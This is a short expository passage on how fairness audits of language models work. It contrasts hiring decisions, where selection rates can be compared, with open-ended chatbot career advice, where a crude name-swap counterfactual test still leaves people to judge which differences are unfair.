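The formal definitions assume a clear decision and a recorded outcome, which some uses of language models lack. If an employer uses a language model to accept or reject job applications, an auditor can compare selection rates as with an older program. But if people ask a chatbot for career advice, there is no yes-or-no answer to count and usually no record of whether the advice was good. An auditor could send the same question under different names and compare the replies, as a crude test of counterfactual fairness, but someone would still have to decide which differences were unfair.
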